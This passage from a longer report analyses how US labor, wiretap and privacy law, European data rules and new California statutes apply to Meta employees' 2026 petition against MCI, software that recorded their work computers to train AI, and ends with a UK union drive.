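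In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded "managerial employees", who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out, whether or not anyone reports to them. A product manager who decides small features probably isn't managerial, but a director who sets the strategy for Instagram probably is. The lawyer among the signers may be an ordinary professional employee. She would have a weaker claim if she advised executives on labor relations. Her duties to her client would also limit what she could say in public.

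A contingent worker whom a staffing firm employs and sends to Meta is still an employee under the act. Section 7 doesn't require people acting together to have the same employer, so she could sign the petition alongside Meta's own staff. If Meta got the staffing firm to remove her for signing, she could file an unfair labor practice charge against either company or both, though she might struggle to find out which of them made the decision. The act excludes independent contractors, meaning people who are in business for themselves. Here too, the facts of the job matter more than the wording of the contract.

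### Leaflets

The Supreme Court's decision in *Republic Aviation v. NLRB* (1945) allows employees to solicit support from each other on company property during their own time, unless the employer can show special circumstances. An aircraft maker on Long Island had fired a worker for handing out union application cards during lunch. The company broke the law by enforcing a blanket ban on soliciting, whether or not it was hostile to unions. According to the law firm Benesch (2026), a federal appeals court told the National Labor Relations Board in September 2026 to follow the decision in a dispute over union insignia at Starbucks.

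The Board treats leaflets differently from conversation because discarded leaflets create litter. In *Stoddard-Quirk* (1962), it allowed employers to ban leaflets in working areas at all times, but not in nonworking areas during employees' own time. Asking a colleague to sign a petition is solicitation, so an employee could ask at a desk if both were on a break.

At Meta, cafeterias, vending machines and bathrooms are clearly nonworking areas. A meeting room usually isn't, and Meta could enforce a general ban on leaving leaflets there. Spaces that mix work and leisure, such as an open office floor with sofas and a coffee machine, are harder to classify. It is also harder to tell when salaried engineers without fixed breaks are on working time. Employees left many of the flyers lying around instead of handing them out, which strengthens the usual objection about litter.

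Even in a working area, Meta could enforce a ban on leaflets only if it treated other leaflets the same way. If it let employees leave chess club invitations in meeting rooms but disciplined someone for leaving the MCI flyer, the unequal treatment would be good evidence against Meta.

### Posters

Employees have no general right to post notices on their employer's walls, so an employer may forbid all posters or allow only official ones. But if it lets staff put up their own notices, it can't take some down because they concern working conditions.

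The Board applied much the same principle on 11 June 2026. According to the NLRB's (2026) summary, the US Postal Service violated Section 8(a)(1) by maintaining a rule against collecting petition signatures on its property and by prohibiting employees from posting material about their working conditions on its community bulletin boards. Two Republican members and one Democrat took part in the decision, so protection for workplace petitions doesn't depend on a Democratic majority.

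Another decision that spring concerned signs that a union had put up during an organizing campaign at Aqua-Chem in Tennessee. The company removed them, and the Board ordered it to give them back, according to the NLRB (2026). But the signs stood on a public right-of-way, where the company had no property rights to rely on, whereas Meta's walls belong to Meta or its landlord.

The two employees who told WIRED that Meta had removed some posters didn't say what else was on the walls, so nobody can tell whether the removals were lawful. If a cleaner cleared every unofficial notice from a corridor, Meta did nothing wrong, but if someone took down the petition posters and left an advertisement for a used bicycle, Meta would need to explain the difference. The Board has in the past let employers distinguish between types of notice, for example by allowing personal sales but not appeals for outside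 organizations. That would give Meta only a partial defense, because a petition by its own employees doesn't easily count as an appeal for an outside organization.

### Posts on the internal network

Much of the argument over MCI happened on Meta's own computer systems, where employees have fewer rights than in the cafeteria. Under *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), an employer can generally restrict its email and other IT systems to business use, even if this stops employees from using them to organize. The Board made an exception where employees have no other reasonable way to reach each other. Meta's staff probably would not qualify, because they had personal phones, a public website and flyers.

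Meta could therefore have banned all nonwork discussion from its forums, but it let thousands of people comment on company decisions. It couldn't then single people out for punishment because their comments about MCI supported a group protest. The disappearance of the post that analysed MCI's log files raises the same problem as the posters. Meta could probably have lawfully deleted the post under a rule it applied to everyone, such as one on security details, but not because the post helped the petition.

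### Which Board rules stand in December 2026

The Board can overturn its earlier decisions, and control of it usually changes with the presidency. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed James Macy and gave David Prouty a second term. Republicans now have a 3–1 majority, made up of Macy, Scott Mayer and the chairman, James Murphy, and one seat is vacant, according to Parsons Behle's *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents* (2026). By tradition the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes, so all three Republicans have to agree.

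Later that month, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) listed the precedents that Carey wants the Board to reconsider. She told the agency's regional offices to prosecute cases under existing law until the Board reconsiders those precedents.

| Decision | What it means for employees | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Republic Aviation* (1945) and *Stoddard-Quirk* (1962) | They may solicit on their own time and leaflet in nonworking areas | In force |
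| *Caesars Entertainment* (2019) | They have no general right to organize on company IT systems | In force, and Carey won't challenge it |
| *General Motors* (2020) | The employer may punish abuse during a protest if it would do so anyway | Restored in September 2026 |
| *Miller Plastic* (2023) | All the circumstances decide whether one person's complaint is concerted | Carey wants the Board to revisit it |
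| *Stericycle* (2023) | A neutral-sounding work rule may be unlawful if it would discourage protest | Carey has asked the Board to overturn it |
| *McLaren Macomb* (2023) | A severance offer can't require broad silence about the workplace | Carey has asked the Board to overturn it |

*Lion Elastomers* was the first precedent that the enlarged majority reversed, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The reversal is an imperfect guide to what the majority will do next, because an appeals court had already thrown out the 2023 decision and Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) describes the reversal as mostly procedural. Still, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, expects the Board to decide more major issues in 2026 and 2027.

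Overturning *Miller Plastic* or *Stericycle* would hurt people who complain alone or challenge a handbook rule. It would make little difference to the petition, because the petition is protected by the text of Section 7 and by Supreme Court decisions that the Board can't overturn.

### An engineer who signs and loses her job

Suppose a software engineer signs the petition on 8 May and Meta lays her off on 20 May. Section 7 protects the signature, but Meta may have chosen her for another reason. To find out, the Board uses a test from *Wright Line* (1980), which Nutter sets out. The general counsel must show that:

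1. the engineer took part in protected activity
2. Meta knew about it
3. Meta was hostile to it.

If she succeeds, Meta can still win by proving that it would have laid the engineer off anyway.

Signing the petition satisfies the first part. For the second part, the engineer's name and job title were on a public website, but the Board would want to know whether the people who chose her had seen them. A director who had never looked at the petition couldn't have picked her because of it, unless someone who had looked told him to pick her.

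Most such cases would fail on the third part. Employers rarely write down an unlawful motive, so the Board accepts indirect evidence, such as a hostile remark by a manager, an explanation that keeps changing, or lenient treatment of similar colleagues who didn't sign. Suspicious timing also helps, and twelve days is a short gap. But Meta had been planning large layoffs since at least March, and it announced their size two weeks before the petition began. If her name was already on the layoff list by 7 May, her signature can't have caused her layoff. She might do better to rely on an earlier action, such as joining the internal protests on 21 April.

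Statistics could help her. Meta laid off about 10 percent of its staff, so about 100 of every 1,000 signers would have lost their jobs by chance if signers were typical employees. A figure much above 120 would be unlikely unless signing and layoffs were somehow connected. But the signers weren't typical. Managers lost their jobs in large numbers and probably signed less often than engineers, so the fair comparison is between signers and non-signers with the same job in the same part of the company. Meta has the records for this comparison, and the petition's organizers could make a rough version by asking signers whether they still worked there.

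If she does show that Meta was hostile, Meta could answer with a ranking of her team from April or a decision to close her whole project. A ranking drawn up in June, after she complained, would be much less convincing.

An employer with a real economic reason to cut jobs can still break the law if it uses layoffs to get rid of particular people. On 28 May 2026 the Board found that Nitro Construction Services in West Virginia had unlawfully laid off two employees because of their protected activities (NLRB, 2026).

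### A manager who signs

If Meta fired an engineering manager for signing the petition, the firing would generally be lawful under the NLRA as long as she was a supervisor under Section 2(11), even if Meta gave that reason in writing. In *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982), the Board held that the act doesn't protect supervisors who join their employees' protest, even when firing them might frighten the employees.

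She would have a case if Meta fired her for refusing to break the law. For example, her director might tell her to find out who on her team had signed the petition and give them poor ratings. Punishing her for refusing would interfere with the team's rights, so the act would protect her.

Meta's restructuring may have changed who falls into this group. Managers who lost all their reports in May and became engineers again would regain their rights as employees. Engineers who took charge of several people in one of the new "pods" might have lost some of those rights without noticing.

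Meta is also responsible for what its supervisors say, so a manager who warned her team that signing the petition would hurt their careers could put the company in breach of Section 8(a)(1), even if no one above her had approved the warning.

### An employee who refuses the software

WIRED's sources described employees who kept ignoring the notification to install MCI. An employee who does this quietly, for her own reasons, isn't acting with anyone, so Section 7 doesn't apply. Meta could treat it as ordinary insubordination, provided it had told her to install the software. The pop-up seemed to ask for permission, which might give her an excuse at first, but the excuse is weaker if she had read Bosworth's statement that there was no opt-out on a work laptop.

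Refusing as a group solves the first problem, but it may be a partial strike, which the Board doesn't protect. In a partial strike, employees stay on the job and on the payroll while refusing some of their work or accepting only some of the employer's terms. Ten engineers who say they will keep coding but won't install MCI would probably fall under this rule. They could argue that installing the software isn't part of their work, since it produces training data and no code, but the rule also covers employees who set their own conditions for working.

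The same ten engineers would be better protected from being fired if they stopped working altogether. A walkout over MCI would be a strike, as in *Washington Aluminum*, and Meta couldn't fire them for it. But Meta could hire permanent replacements and would then have to take the strikers back only as jobs opened up, which makes striking unattractive during a month of mass layoffs.

An employee who delays installing the software keeps some legal protection. If hundreds of people delayed and Meta disciplined only those who had signed the petition, the *Wright Line* test would apply, and Meta's failure to discipline the others would be strong evidence that the petition was its motive. The law also protects employees who demand that Meta make the software optional, even if it doesn't protect them when they treat it as optional. Whether Meta may lawfully record its staff depends mostly on other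 laws.

### Filing a charge

An employee has to enforce the NLRA by filing an unfair labor practice charge with a regional office of the NLRB, because she can't sue Meta under the act herself. Filing is free and doesn't require a lawyer. The office investigates and, if it finds merit, tries to settle the case. If that fails, it issues a complaint in the general counsel's name, and an administrative law judge hears the case. Either side can then appeal to the Board, and after that to a federal appeals court. If the office dismisses the charge, the employee can appeal to the general counsel, but no court will review the general counsel's decision not to prosecute.

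The laid-off employees who accuse Meta of AI-assisted discrimination are using other laws, which do allow private claims. Meta argued in August that the employees could get everything they had asked the court for in the individual arbitrations they had already started, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). An arbitration agreement can't stop an employee from filing a charge with the NLRB.

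The early stages of a charge favor people who already have documents. Carey (2026), in *Case Handling Guidance*, told regional offices that anyone who files a charge should be ready to present evidence within two weeks, and that the offices shouldn't formally ask the employer for evidence until the employee's own material suggests a violation. This is fairly easy for removed posters, since a few photographs of the wall would be enough. It is much harder for a layoff, because the emails and rankings that would show the motive are on Meta's computers, which the employee lost access to on the day she was laid off.

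The usual remedy for an unlawful firing is reinstatement with back pay, less whatever the employee earned elsewhere in the meantime. An engineer who was out of work for two months and then found a job at the same salary would get about two months' pay, plus interest. The employer also has to post a notice promising not to do it again. The act imposes no fines or punitive damages, so it is a weak deterrent for a company that earned more than $26 billion in a quarter. The remedy is even weaker for an employee on a work visa, who usually has 60 days to find a new sponsor after being fired. The act covers her, but a reinstatement order might come years after she has left the country.

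Since *Thryv* (2022), the Board has also ordered employers to compensate employees for other direct or foreseeable financial losses. The National Law Review's *NLRB Refrain From Overturning Biden-Era Precedent* (2026) reports that it did so as recently as January 2026, in a case where it also ordered the employer to restore eliminated jobs. The courts disagree about whether the Board has this power. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* lists the Fifth and Sixth Circuits as rejecting it and the Ninth, which covers California and Washington state, as accepting it. Meta's employees in those states can't be sure the Ninth Circuit would hear their case, because a company that loses before the Board may appeal in any circuit where it does business. Carey wants the Board to reconsider these remedies.

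Any of this could take a long time. In the Postal Service case, the Board ruled two years and nine months after the judge did. Carey has made speed her priority. She reports that the agency has finished investigating 9,247 of the cases that were waiting when she arrived, more than half of the backlog, but investigation is only the first stage of a case.

Under Section 10(b), an employee has six months to file a charge from the time she knew, or should have known, what the employer had done. The deadline was 12 November for a poster that Meta took down on 12 May, and 20 November for a layoff that it announced by email on 20 May, even if the employee stayed on the payroll for some weeks. An employee who missed the deadline has lost the claim, unless somebody had already filed a closely related charge that the NLRB can amend. In early December, employees could still file over anything Meta had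 done since early June.

### Meta's record at the NLRB

The NLRB's public case records list three charges filed against Meta between the petition and the end of July. None of the records has enough detail to connect its charge to MCI.

| Date filed (2026) | Location | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Bellevue, Washington | Coercive actions ("Surveillance, etc") | Open |
| 16 July | Bellevue, Washington | Coercive statements, such as threats or promises | Open |
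| 30 July | Palo Alto, California | Retaliation, discharge or discipline for concerted activities | Open |

The May charge in the NLRB's *Meta Platforms* (2026) may be unrelated to the protest, even though it came six days after the flyers and mentions surveillance. "Surveillance" is a standard category in NLRB cases and usually means spying on employees' protected activity, such as noting who attends a union meeting, rather than monitoring their work. Someone had filed a charge against Meta under the same heading in January 2024, according to the NLRB's *Meta* (2024), and another followed in February 2026, two months before the company announced MCI. The people who filed those two charges later withdrew them.

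An individual filed the charge in the NLRB's *Meta* (2026) on 30 July. It could be a complaint by someone who lost her job after signing the petition, but its form would also fit many other disputes. The 16 July charge, in a separate record also titled *Meta* (2026), could concern a manager's warning about the petition or a remark about something else.

Meta's earlier cases have mostly ended quietly. The person who filed a June 2025 charge over "coercive rules" withdrew it in April 2026, according to the NLRB's *Meta* (2025). The agency dismissed a February 2025 charge that same month, and the NLRB's *Meta Platforms* (2025) shows that an appeal had been filed by the end of May. A withdrawal can mean that the evidence was weak or that the company settled, and the public records don't show which.

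The exception concerns agreements Meta offered to employees it laid off in an earlier round. The NLRB found that the agreements' confidentiality terms unlawfully stopped people from discussing workplace conditions, according to HRD America's *Meta workers are posting flyers in bathroom stalls* (2026). This is probably the case that began with a charge filed in Seattle on 22 February 2023, one day after the Board decided *McLaren Macomb*. The NLRB's *Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023) still listed that charge as open in January 2026, so the ruling may not be final.

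Under *McLaren Macomb*, Meta can't make severance pay for the employees it laid off in May conditional on their silence about MCI as a working condition. It can still protect genuine trade secrets and ask them to give up some legal claims. Managers don't have this protection. Carey has asked the Board to overturn the decision in a case against Valley Radiology. If the Board agrees, employers will have more freedom to require silence in exchange for severance pay.

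## Whether the law limits the tracking itself

Meta's employees don't have to show that MCI was illegal for the NLRA to protect their petition, just as the workers in *Washington Aluminum* didn't have to show that their cold workshop was illegal. But that protection doesn't oblige Meta to stop recording. Whether Meta could record its staff depends mainly on wiretap, privacy and labor laws, which leave US employers a great deal of freedom. None clearly prohibited MCI. The most serious legal doubts concern California's privacy act and the people who wrote to Meta employees without knowing that software might record their messages.

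### Why employers can record their own computers

A private employer in the United States can generally record what happens on its own computers unless a specific law forbids it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by companies, and Congress has never passed a general privacy act. In TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*, Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, gives this as the reason Meta could run such a program.

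An employee can still sue for invasion of privacy under state law, but she must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which a clear monitoring policy usually removes. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California woman had emailed her lawyer from a work account after her employer warned that it might inspect messages. The court compared this to talking to the lawyer loudly in the company's conference room with the door open.

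Personal accounts get more protection. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer stayed confidential because she had used a personal, password-protected account, even though the company laptop she used had saved copies of the pages. Meta's employees had a more explicit warning than she did, since Bosworth told them MCI could record Gmail. That would make a privacy suit harder to win, at least for those who saw his reply.

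### The federal wiretap law

Federal law makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, such as an email or chat message. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). Organizations also risk fines of up to $500,000 and lawsuits for damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

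Much of what MCI recorded probably falls outside this law. Mouse movements don't communicate anything to another person. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that interception means acquiring a message in transit, so a snapshot of an email that arrived an hour ago may not count as interception. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California dismissed a wiretap charge against a man accused of secretly attaching a keylogger to an office computer, because the keystrokes were only traveling from the keyboard to the machine. The law might cover software that captures a chat message as it arrives.

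If MCI did intercept messages, Meta would rely on consent. Federal law allows an interception if one party to the communication consented beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud). Courts often infer consent when someone knows about the recording and carries on. Meta's employees had little choice, but pressure to keep a job wouldn't necessarily invalidate their consent.

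Consent has limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman knew that her employer monitored sales calls, but a supervisor also listened in when a friend phoned to ask about her interview for another job. The Eleventh Circuit held that her consent to the monitoring of sales calls didn't extend to personal ones. A Meta employee could similarly argue that she had agreed to a tool that learned how people use menus, not one that copied her messages. Her argument would be weaker after Meta told staff in a question-and-answer document that MCI recorded emails and direct messages.

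The wiretap law also lets a company that runs an email or chat service intercept messages when this is necessary to provide the service or protect the company's property. Scanning for stolen files fits this exception well, but training AI on the messages doesn't, so Meta couldn't easily rely on the exception instead of consent.

### Notice laws in New York and other states

New York requires private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new hires written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post it where employees can see it. Under the New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022), the notice must warn that monitoring may happen at any time and by any lawful means. It doesn't have to explain what the employer will do with the recordings. Someone who joined Meta's New York office in 2023 may therefore have received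 all the notice the law required for a program Meta announced three years later.

The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that. Meta's net income in early 2026 was about $3,300 a second, more than the largest of these fines. Employees can't sue, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Employee Monitoring* (2021). Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws, but such laws do little to restrain an employer willing to announce its monitoring.

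### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over the personal information that large businesses hold about them, and since 2023 it has fully covered employees. The petition cited four of these rights, but each has exceptions or practical limits that would make it hard to use against MCI.

| Right | What an employee could ask for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
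| To know | What Meta collected about her and why | Her recordings also contain other people's messages, and her request can't override their rights |
| To delete | Removal of her recordings | A company may keep data for internal uses that its employees would reasonably expect |
| To correct | Changes to inaccurate information | A recording of what she did is rarely inaccurate |
| To limit | Restrictions on the use of sensitive information | The right applies only if the company uses the information to infer things about her |

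The right to limit the use of sensitive information probably doesn't apply if Meta, as it said, wanted to teach models how people use computers, not to draw conclusions about individuals. Otherwise, it looks like the most useful of the four rights, because sensitive information includes Social Security numbers, health details, immigration status, union membership and the contents of emails not meant for the company, all of which could appear on an employee's screen.

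The act partly supports Meta's statement that it couldn't find an individual's data. A business that normally keeps data in a form that isn't personal doesn't have to link it back to a person. But this exception wouldn't cover snapshots that show the employee's name, and Meta's explanation is less convincing because software that reads text in images could probably find many of them.

The petition didn't make the strongest argument against MCI under California law. The act requires a company's collection of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose, and Meta could have asked for volunteers, recorded fewer apps or left out Gmail. Meta could respond that it needed realistic recordings of ordinary work. That is a fair answer for internal engineering tools but a poor one for Gmail, since people can demonstrate how to use an inbox without exposing their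 own email.

Newer California rules, in force since January 2026, also require a business to assess the risks before it starts processing sensitive personal information, with narrow exceptions for tasks such as payroll. MCI started in April and could record Gmail, so Meta very likely needed such an assessment. The petition's organizers may have been asking to see this kind of review, but the rules don't entitle employees to read it. While the state was drafting the rules, a coalition complained in a letter published by the privacy organization EPIC (2025) that each draft had conceded more to business and that the latest failed to give workers the protection the act was meant to provide.

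Employees can't sue over most violations of the act. They depend on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to seek penalties of a few thousand dollars per violation, which could add up to a large sum for a program covering thousands of people. The act allows private suits after some data breaches, but an exposure inside the company, like the one in June, may not qualify. The act also forbids retaliation against employees for using their rights, so filing a request is one of the safer ways to challenge MCI.

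### People who never agreed

An employee's screen shows messages from people who may never have heard of MCI. The federal wiretap law requires consent from only one party to a conversation. If MCI records an email from an employee's sister about a divorce, the sister has no federal wiretap claim as long as the employee's consent covered the message.

California's wiretap law is stricter. It requires everyone involved to consent before someone reads a message in transit, and it lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. A job applicant in San Diego who wrote to a Meta recruiter might try to sue under it. Meta could respond that the applicant was writing to the company, which can't eavesdrop on its own correspondence. That defense is much weaker for the sister's email, though she would still have to show that MCI captured it in transit.

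Outsiders in California have rights under the privacy act too, but people can't ask Meta to delete a recording they don't know exists. Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gives Facebook and Instagram users some indirect protection. It requires the company to review privacy risks to users before it introduces a new practice involving their information. This may be what Bosworth meant by "the usual kind" of review. Such a review would cover the user data that employees handle, but not necessarily the employees' own data.

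### Why Meta left out Europe

In Europe, an employer needs a legal reason before it starts processing personal data, whoever owns the computer. The GDPR allows consent as one such reason, but employees must give it freely and be able to withdraw it later. Consent requested by an employer rarely counts as freely given, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. A pop-up would meet neither requirement if nobody could opt out.

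Meta could have tried to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. It would have had to show that it needed the recordings and that its need outweighed the effect on employees, which is difficult when other developers pay volunteers. Health information has stricter conditions. The maximum fine for a serious violation is 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or several billion dollars for Meta.

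National laws add more obstacles. Article 4 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute applies to equipment that can monitor workers remotely, even if the employer has another purpose. Employers may install it only for organizational or production needs, safety or the protection of property, and only after employee representatives agree or the labor inspectorate gives permission. A 2015 reform exempted tools that employees use to do their jobs, such as laptops. MCI wouldn't easily qualify for this exemption, because engineers don't need it to write code.

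In a 2017 case very similar to Meta's, a German employer told staff that it would log their internet use, then installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. It used the recordings to fire a web developer for doing private work on company time. The Federal Labor Court held that the developer's failure to object was not consent, and that the employer couldn't use the recordings because it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct when it made them. Meta didn't suspect its employees of misconduct either, though it wasn't looking for any, and it wanted to record far more people. If a German workplace has a works council, an elected body that represents employees, the employer also needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff.

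Meta left European computers out of the tracking, but MCI could still record a message from an engineer in Milan to a colleague in California. Meta had notified staff abroad, but under the GDPR, notice alone doesn't give a company a legal basis for using people's data. Meta could argue that the engineer sent the message to the United States herself, though she presumably did so to get an answer, not to provide training data.

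### When monitoring interferes with organizing

US labor law limits surveillance when it interferes with employees' right to act together. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022), a memo from the NLRB's then general counsel to its regional offices, summarizes the settled rules. An employer violates Section 8(a)(1) if it introduces monitoring in response to protected activity, uses existing technology to discover such activity, or gives employees the impression that it is doing so. In a 2018 case Abruzzo cites, the food company AdvancePierre broke the law by reviewing break-room camera footage to watch employees hand out union literature.

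Meta announced MCI about two weeks before the petition began, so it can't have introduced the software in response to the petition. But a manager who searched the recordings for people discussing the petition in Google Chat would clearly be violating the law. If Zuckerberg was right that no human was looking at the recordings, nobody was using them this way.

Monitoring can also discourage organizing without targeting it. An engineer who knows that software is copying her chats may decide not to ask a colleague to sign anything. Abruzzo wanted the Board to act against this as well, and proposed a test:

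1. An employer would presumptively violate the law if its surveillance and management practices, taken as a whole, tended to keep a reasonable employee from protected activity.
2. The employer could respond by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't meet in a less harmful way.
3. The Board would then weigh that need against the employees' rights.
4. If the employer won, it would still normally have to disclose what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information.

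Meta would have struggled with the second step for the same reason as in Europe. It was better prepared for the fourth because it had announced the program's purpose and shared a list of the apps.

The Board never adopted the test. The memo set out what the general counsel intended to argue, and only the Board or the courts can change the law. In February 2025 William Cowen, the acting general counsel under the new Trump administration, withdrew it along with several others. He attributed the decision to an unsustainable backlog, writing in the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing". The settled rules remained in force, but employees no longer had a prosecutor willing to argue for new ones.

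Carey has moved further from Abruzzo's approach. *NLRB Memo Signals Shift in Workplace Rule Enforcement* (Teachout, 2026) reports that in early 2026 she told regional offices to scale back cases that challenge workplace rules only because the rules might discourage protected activity. Her instruction concerns written rules rather than software, but a case against MCI would rest on much the same reasoning, so she would be unlikely to bring one without evidence that Meta had spied on organizers.

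### Bargaining over monitoring

A union would give Meta's US engineers more influence over MCI than any of the privacy laws. Under *Colgate-Palmolive*, Meta would generally have had to bargain with the union before introducing the software. The brewer Anheuser-Busch hid cameras in an area where employees worked and took breaks, then fired five people and disciplined 11 others over what the cameras recorded. The Board found that the company should have bargained over both installing and using the cameras, and the D.C. Circuit (2005) upheld that finding.

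Abruzzo's memo adds that an employer must give the union information about tracking technology and bargain over the use of the data. A union at Meta could therefore have requested details of the privacy safeguards that the petition's organizers wanted to see. It could also have negotiated over which apps MCI recorded, how long Meta kept the data and whether Meta paid employees for it.

The union wouldn't have had a veto, since an employer can usually impose its final offer after a genuine deadlock. Unions can also give up the right to bargain over a subject. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), a dispute over cameras, the Board held that a union gives up this right only if the waiver is "clear and unmistakable", as the National Law Review explains. Carey wants the Board to return to an earlier standard, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026).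 Under that standard, a broad contract clause about management's right to run the business could be enough to waive the right.

Meta had no duty to bargain with its US engineers over MCI because they had no union. The petition couldn't create that duty, however many people signed it, because it didn't ask Meta to recognize a union.

### Whether training data is unpaid work

In *Training Your Replacement One Keystroke at a Time*, Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, calls recordings like Meta's "stealth wage theft". He argues that a recorded employee does two jobs at once. She is paid to write code, but she also produces, without pay, material that her employer can use to automate her work.

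"Theft" is wrong as a description of current US law. Wage law doesn't require a separate payment for each use of an employee's work, so Meta can sell a product for years without paying its engineers again for the code. Employers can also argue that wages pay for an employee's time, and MCI didn't make anyone's day longer. De Stefano accepts that an employer can point to the same title, salary, hours and tasks, and that employers have always learned from how people work.

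This argument is more persuasive as a case for changing the law. Someone who joined Meta in 2020 couldn't have considered this use of her work when she agreed to her salary, and she had no chance to renegotiate when Meta introduced it. De Stefano proposes requiring employers to bargain before they introduce such systems and to pay workers who help automate their own jobs. He also wants the law to treat compulsory training of AI as a substantial change to the job. In Canada, an employee who faces such a change can sometimes treat it as a dismissal and claim notice or severance. Most US employees work at will and have no equivalent claim.

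Payment alone might not satisfy many Meta employees. OpenCUA paid its demonstrators roughly $9 an hour, while an engineer earning $500,000 a year makes about $240 an hour. Even if Meta matched OpenCUA's rate for every recorded hour, her pay would rise by less than 4 percent, which would be poor compensation for losing her job to AI. People who are paid to train AI also worry about it replacing workers. In a Communications Workers of America survey of US data workers, which De Stefano cites, 52 percent said they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36 percent said they were training it to replace their own.

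Some employees have a smaller but more solid claim for reimbursement. California requires employers to cover necessary work expenses, so people who paid extra because MCI used up their home internet allowance could reasonably ask Meta to repay them.

### New laws in 2025 and 2026

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work, which Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes. Even if these laws had been in force in April, none of them would have stopped MCI. The table also includes three earlier bills that didn't become law.

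| California bill | What it requires or would have required | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7 | Limits on automated employment decisions, and notice of their use | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| AB 1221 | 30 days' written notice before an employer introduces a surveillance tool | Not enacted |
| SB 238 | Reports to the state on the surveillance tools an employer uses | Stalled in committee |
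| AB 1331 | No technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, with some exceptions | Signed |
| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 | Human corroboration when an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or fire someone | Signed |
| SB 951 | Information about AI in layoff notices when automation is a substantial cause | Signed |

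AB 1221 would have affected MCI the most. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required a separate, plain-language notice to every worker whom a new tool would affect, even indirectly. Meta announced MCI on 21 April, so under the bill it would have had to wait 30 days, until 21 May, to start recording in California. That was the day after the layoffs. The bill would only have delayed the program, because it didn't require employees to agree. SB 238 passed the state Senate in 2025, but its author canceled an Assembly hearing in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2025).

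AB 1331 became law only after legislators narrowed it. The 2025 version covered several kinds of employee-only areas and would have banned collecting data on how often workers used them, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The state Senate shelved the bill that September. After amendments in August 2026, it passed the Senate 28 to 5 and the Assembly 61 to 7, according to FastDemocracy's *Workplace surveillance* (2026).

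AB 1883 could apply to data like MCI's if an employer used it differently. For example, hesitations and corrections in an employee's typing might reveal stress, and an AI tool that used them to infer the employee's mood would probably be illegal. Teaching a model to use a dropdown menu doesn't require inferring anyone's mood. Employers may still use surveillance tools for other purposes, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026). The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, but if the state counted each of 20,000 employees as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million.

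SB 951 applies only when AI wholly or substantially causes job losses by replacing or automating the work. An employer that cuts staff to help pay for AI, as Gale's explanation of the layoffs suggested Meta was doing, may not have to mention AI in its notice, even if it hopes that AI will eventually do the work.

Business opposition helps explain why the successful bills were narrow. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills that Newsom signed, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. Newsom vetoed SB 7, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", which he thought would affect even harmless tools (Cardman, 2025, *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws*). A law requiring notice of all monitoring software could face the same objection.

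Unions hope other states will follow. In a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the head of its Massachusetts counterpart said it was time for her state to act too. Congress has passed no general law on workplace surveillance. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, introduced in the Senate in 2023, would have required employers to disclose what data they collected and limited how they could use it, but it expired without a vote. Federal action looked unlikely in the autumn of 2026. The day before Newsom signed the California laws, President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and, according to the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, promoted "self-regulation".

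## The union drive among Meta's UK staff

Meta didn't install MCI on computers in Britain, but in May 2026 some of its employees there began organizing a union with United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). British law can require an employer to negotiate with a union that has enough support, but not to act on a petition. By December there was no public sign that UTAW had begun the legal process at Meta.

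### Why British employees organized

WIRED reported in mid-May that the tracking of US staff was the main reason for the British campaign. British employees were worried about their American colleagues and thought Meta might extend the program to the UK. Eleanor Payne, a UTAW representative, called it "a breakdown of trust".

Meta would have had trouble extending MCI to Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the European Union. But MCI could still record messages that British employees sent to colleagues in the United States.

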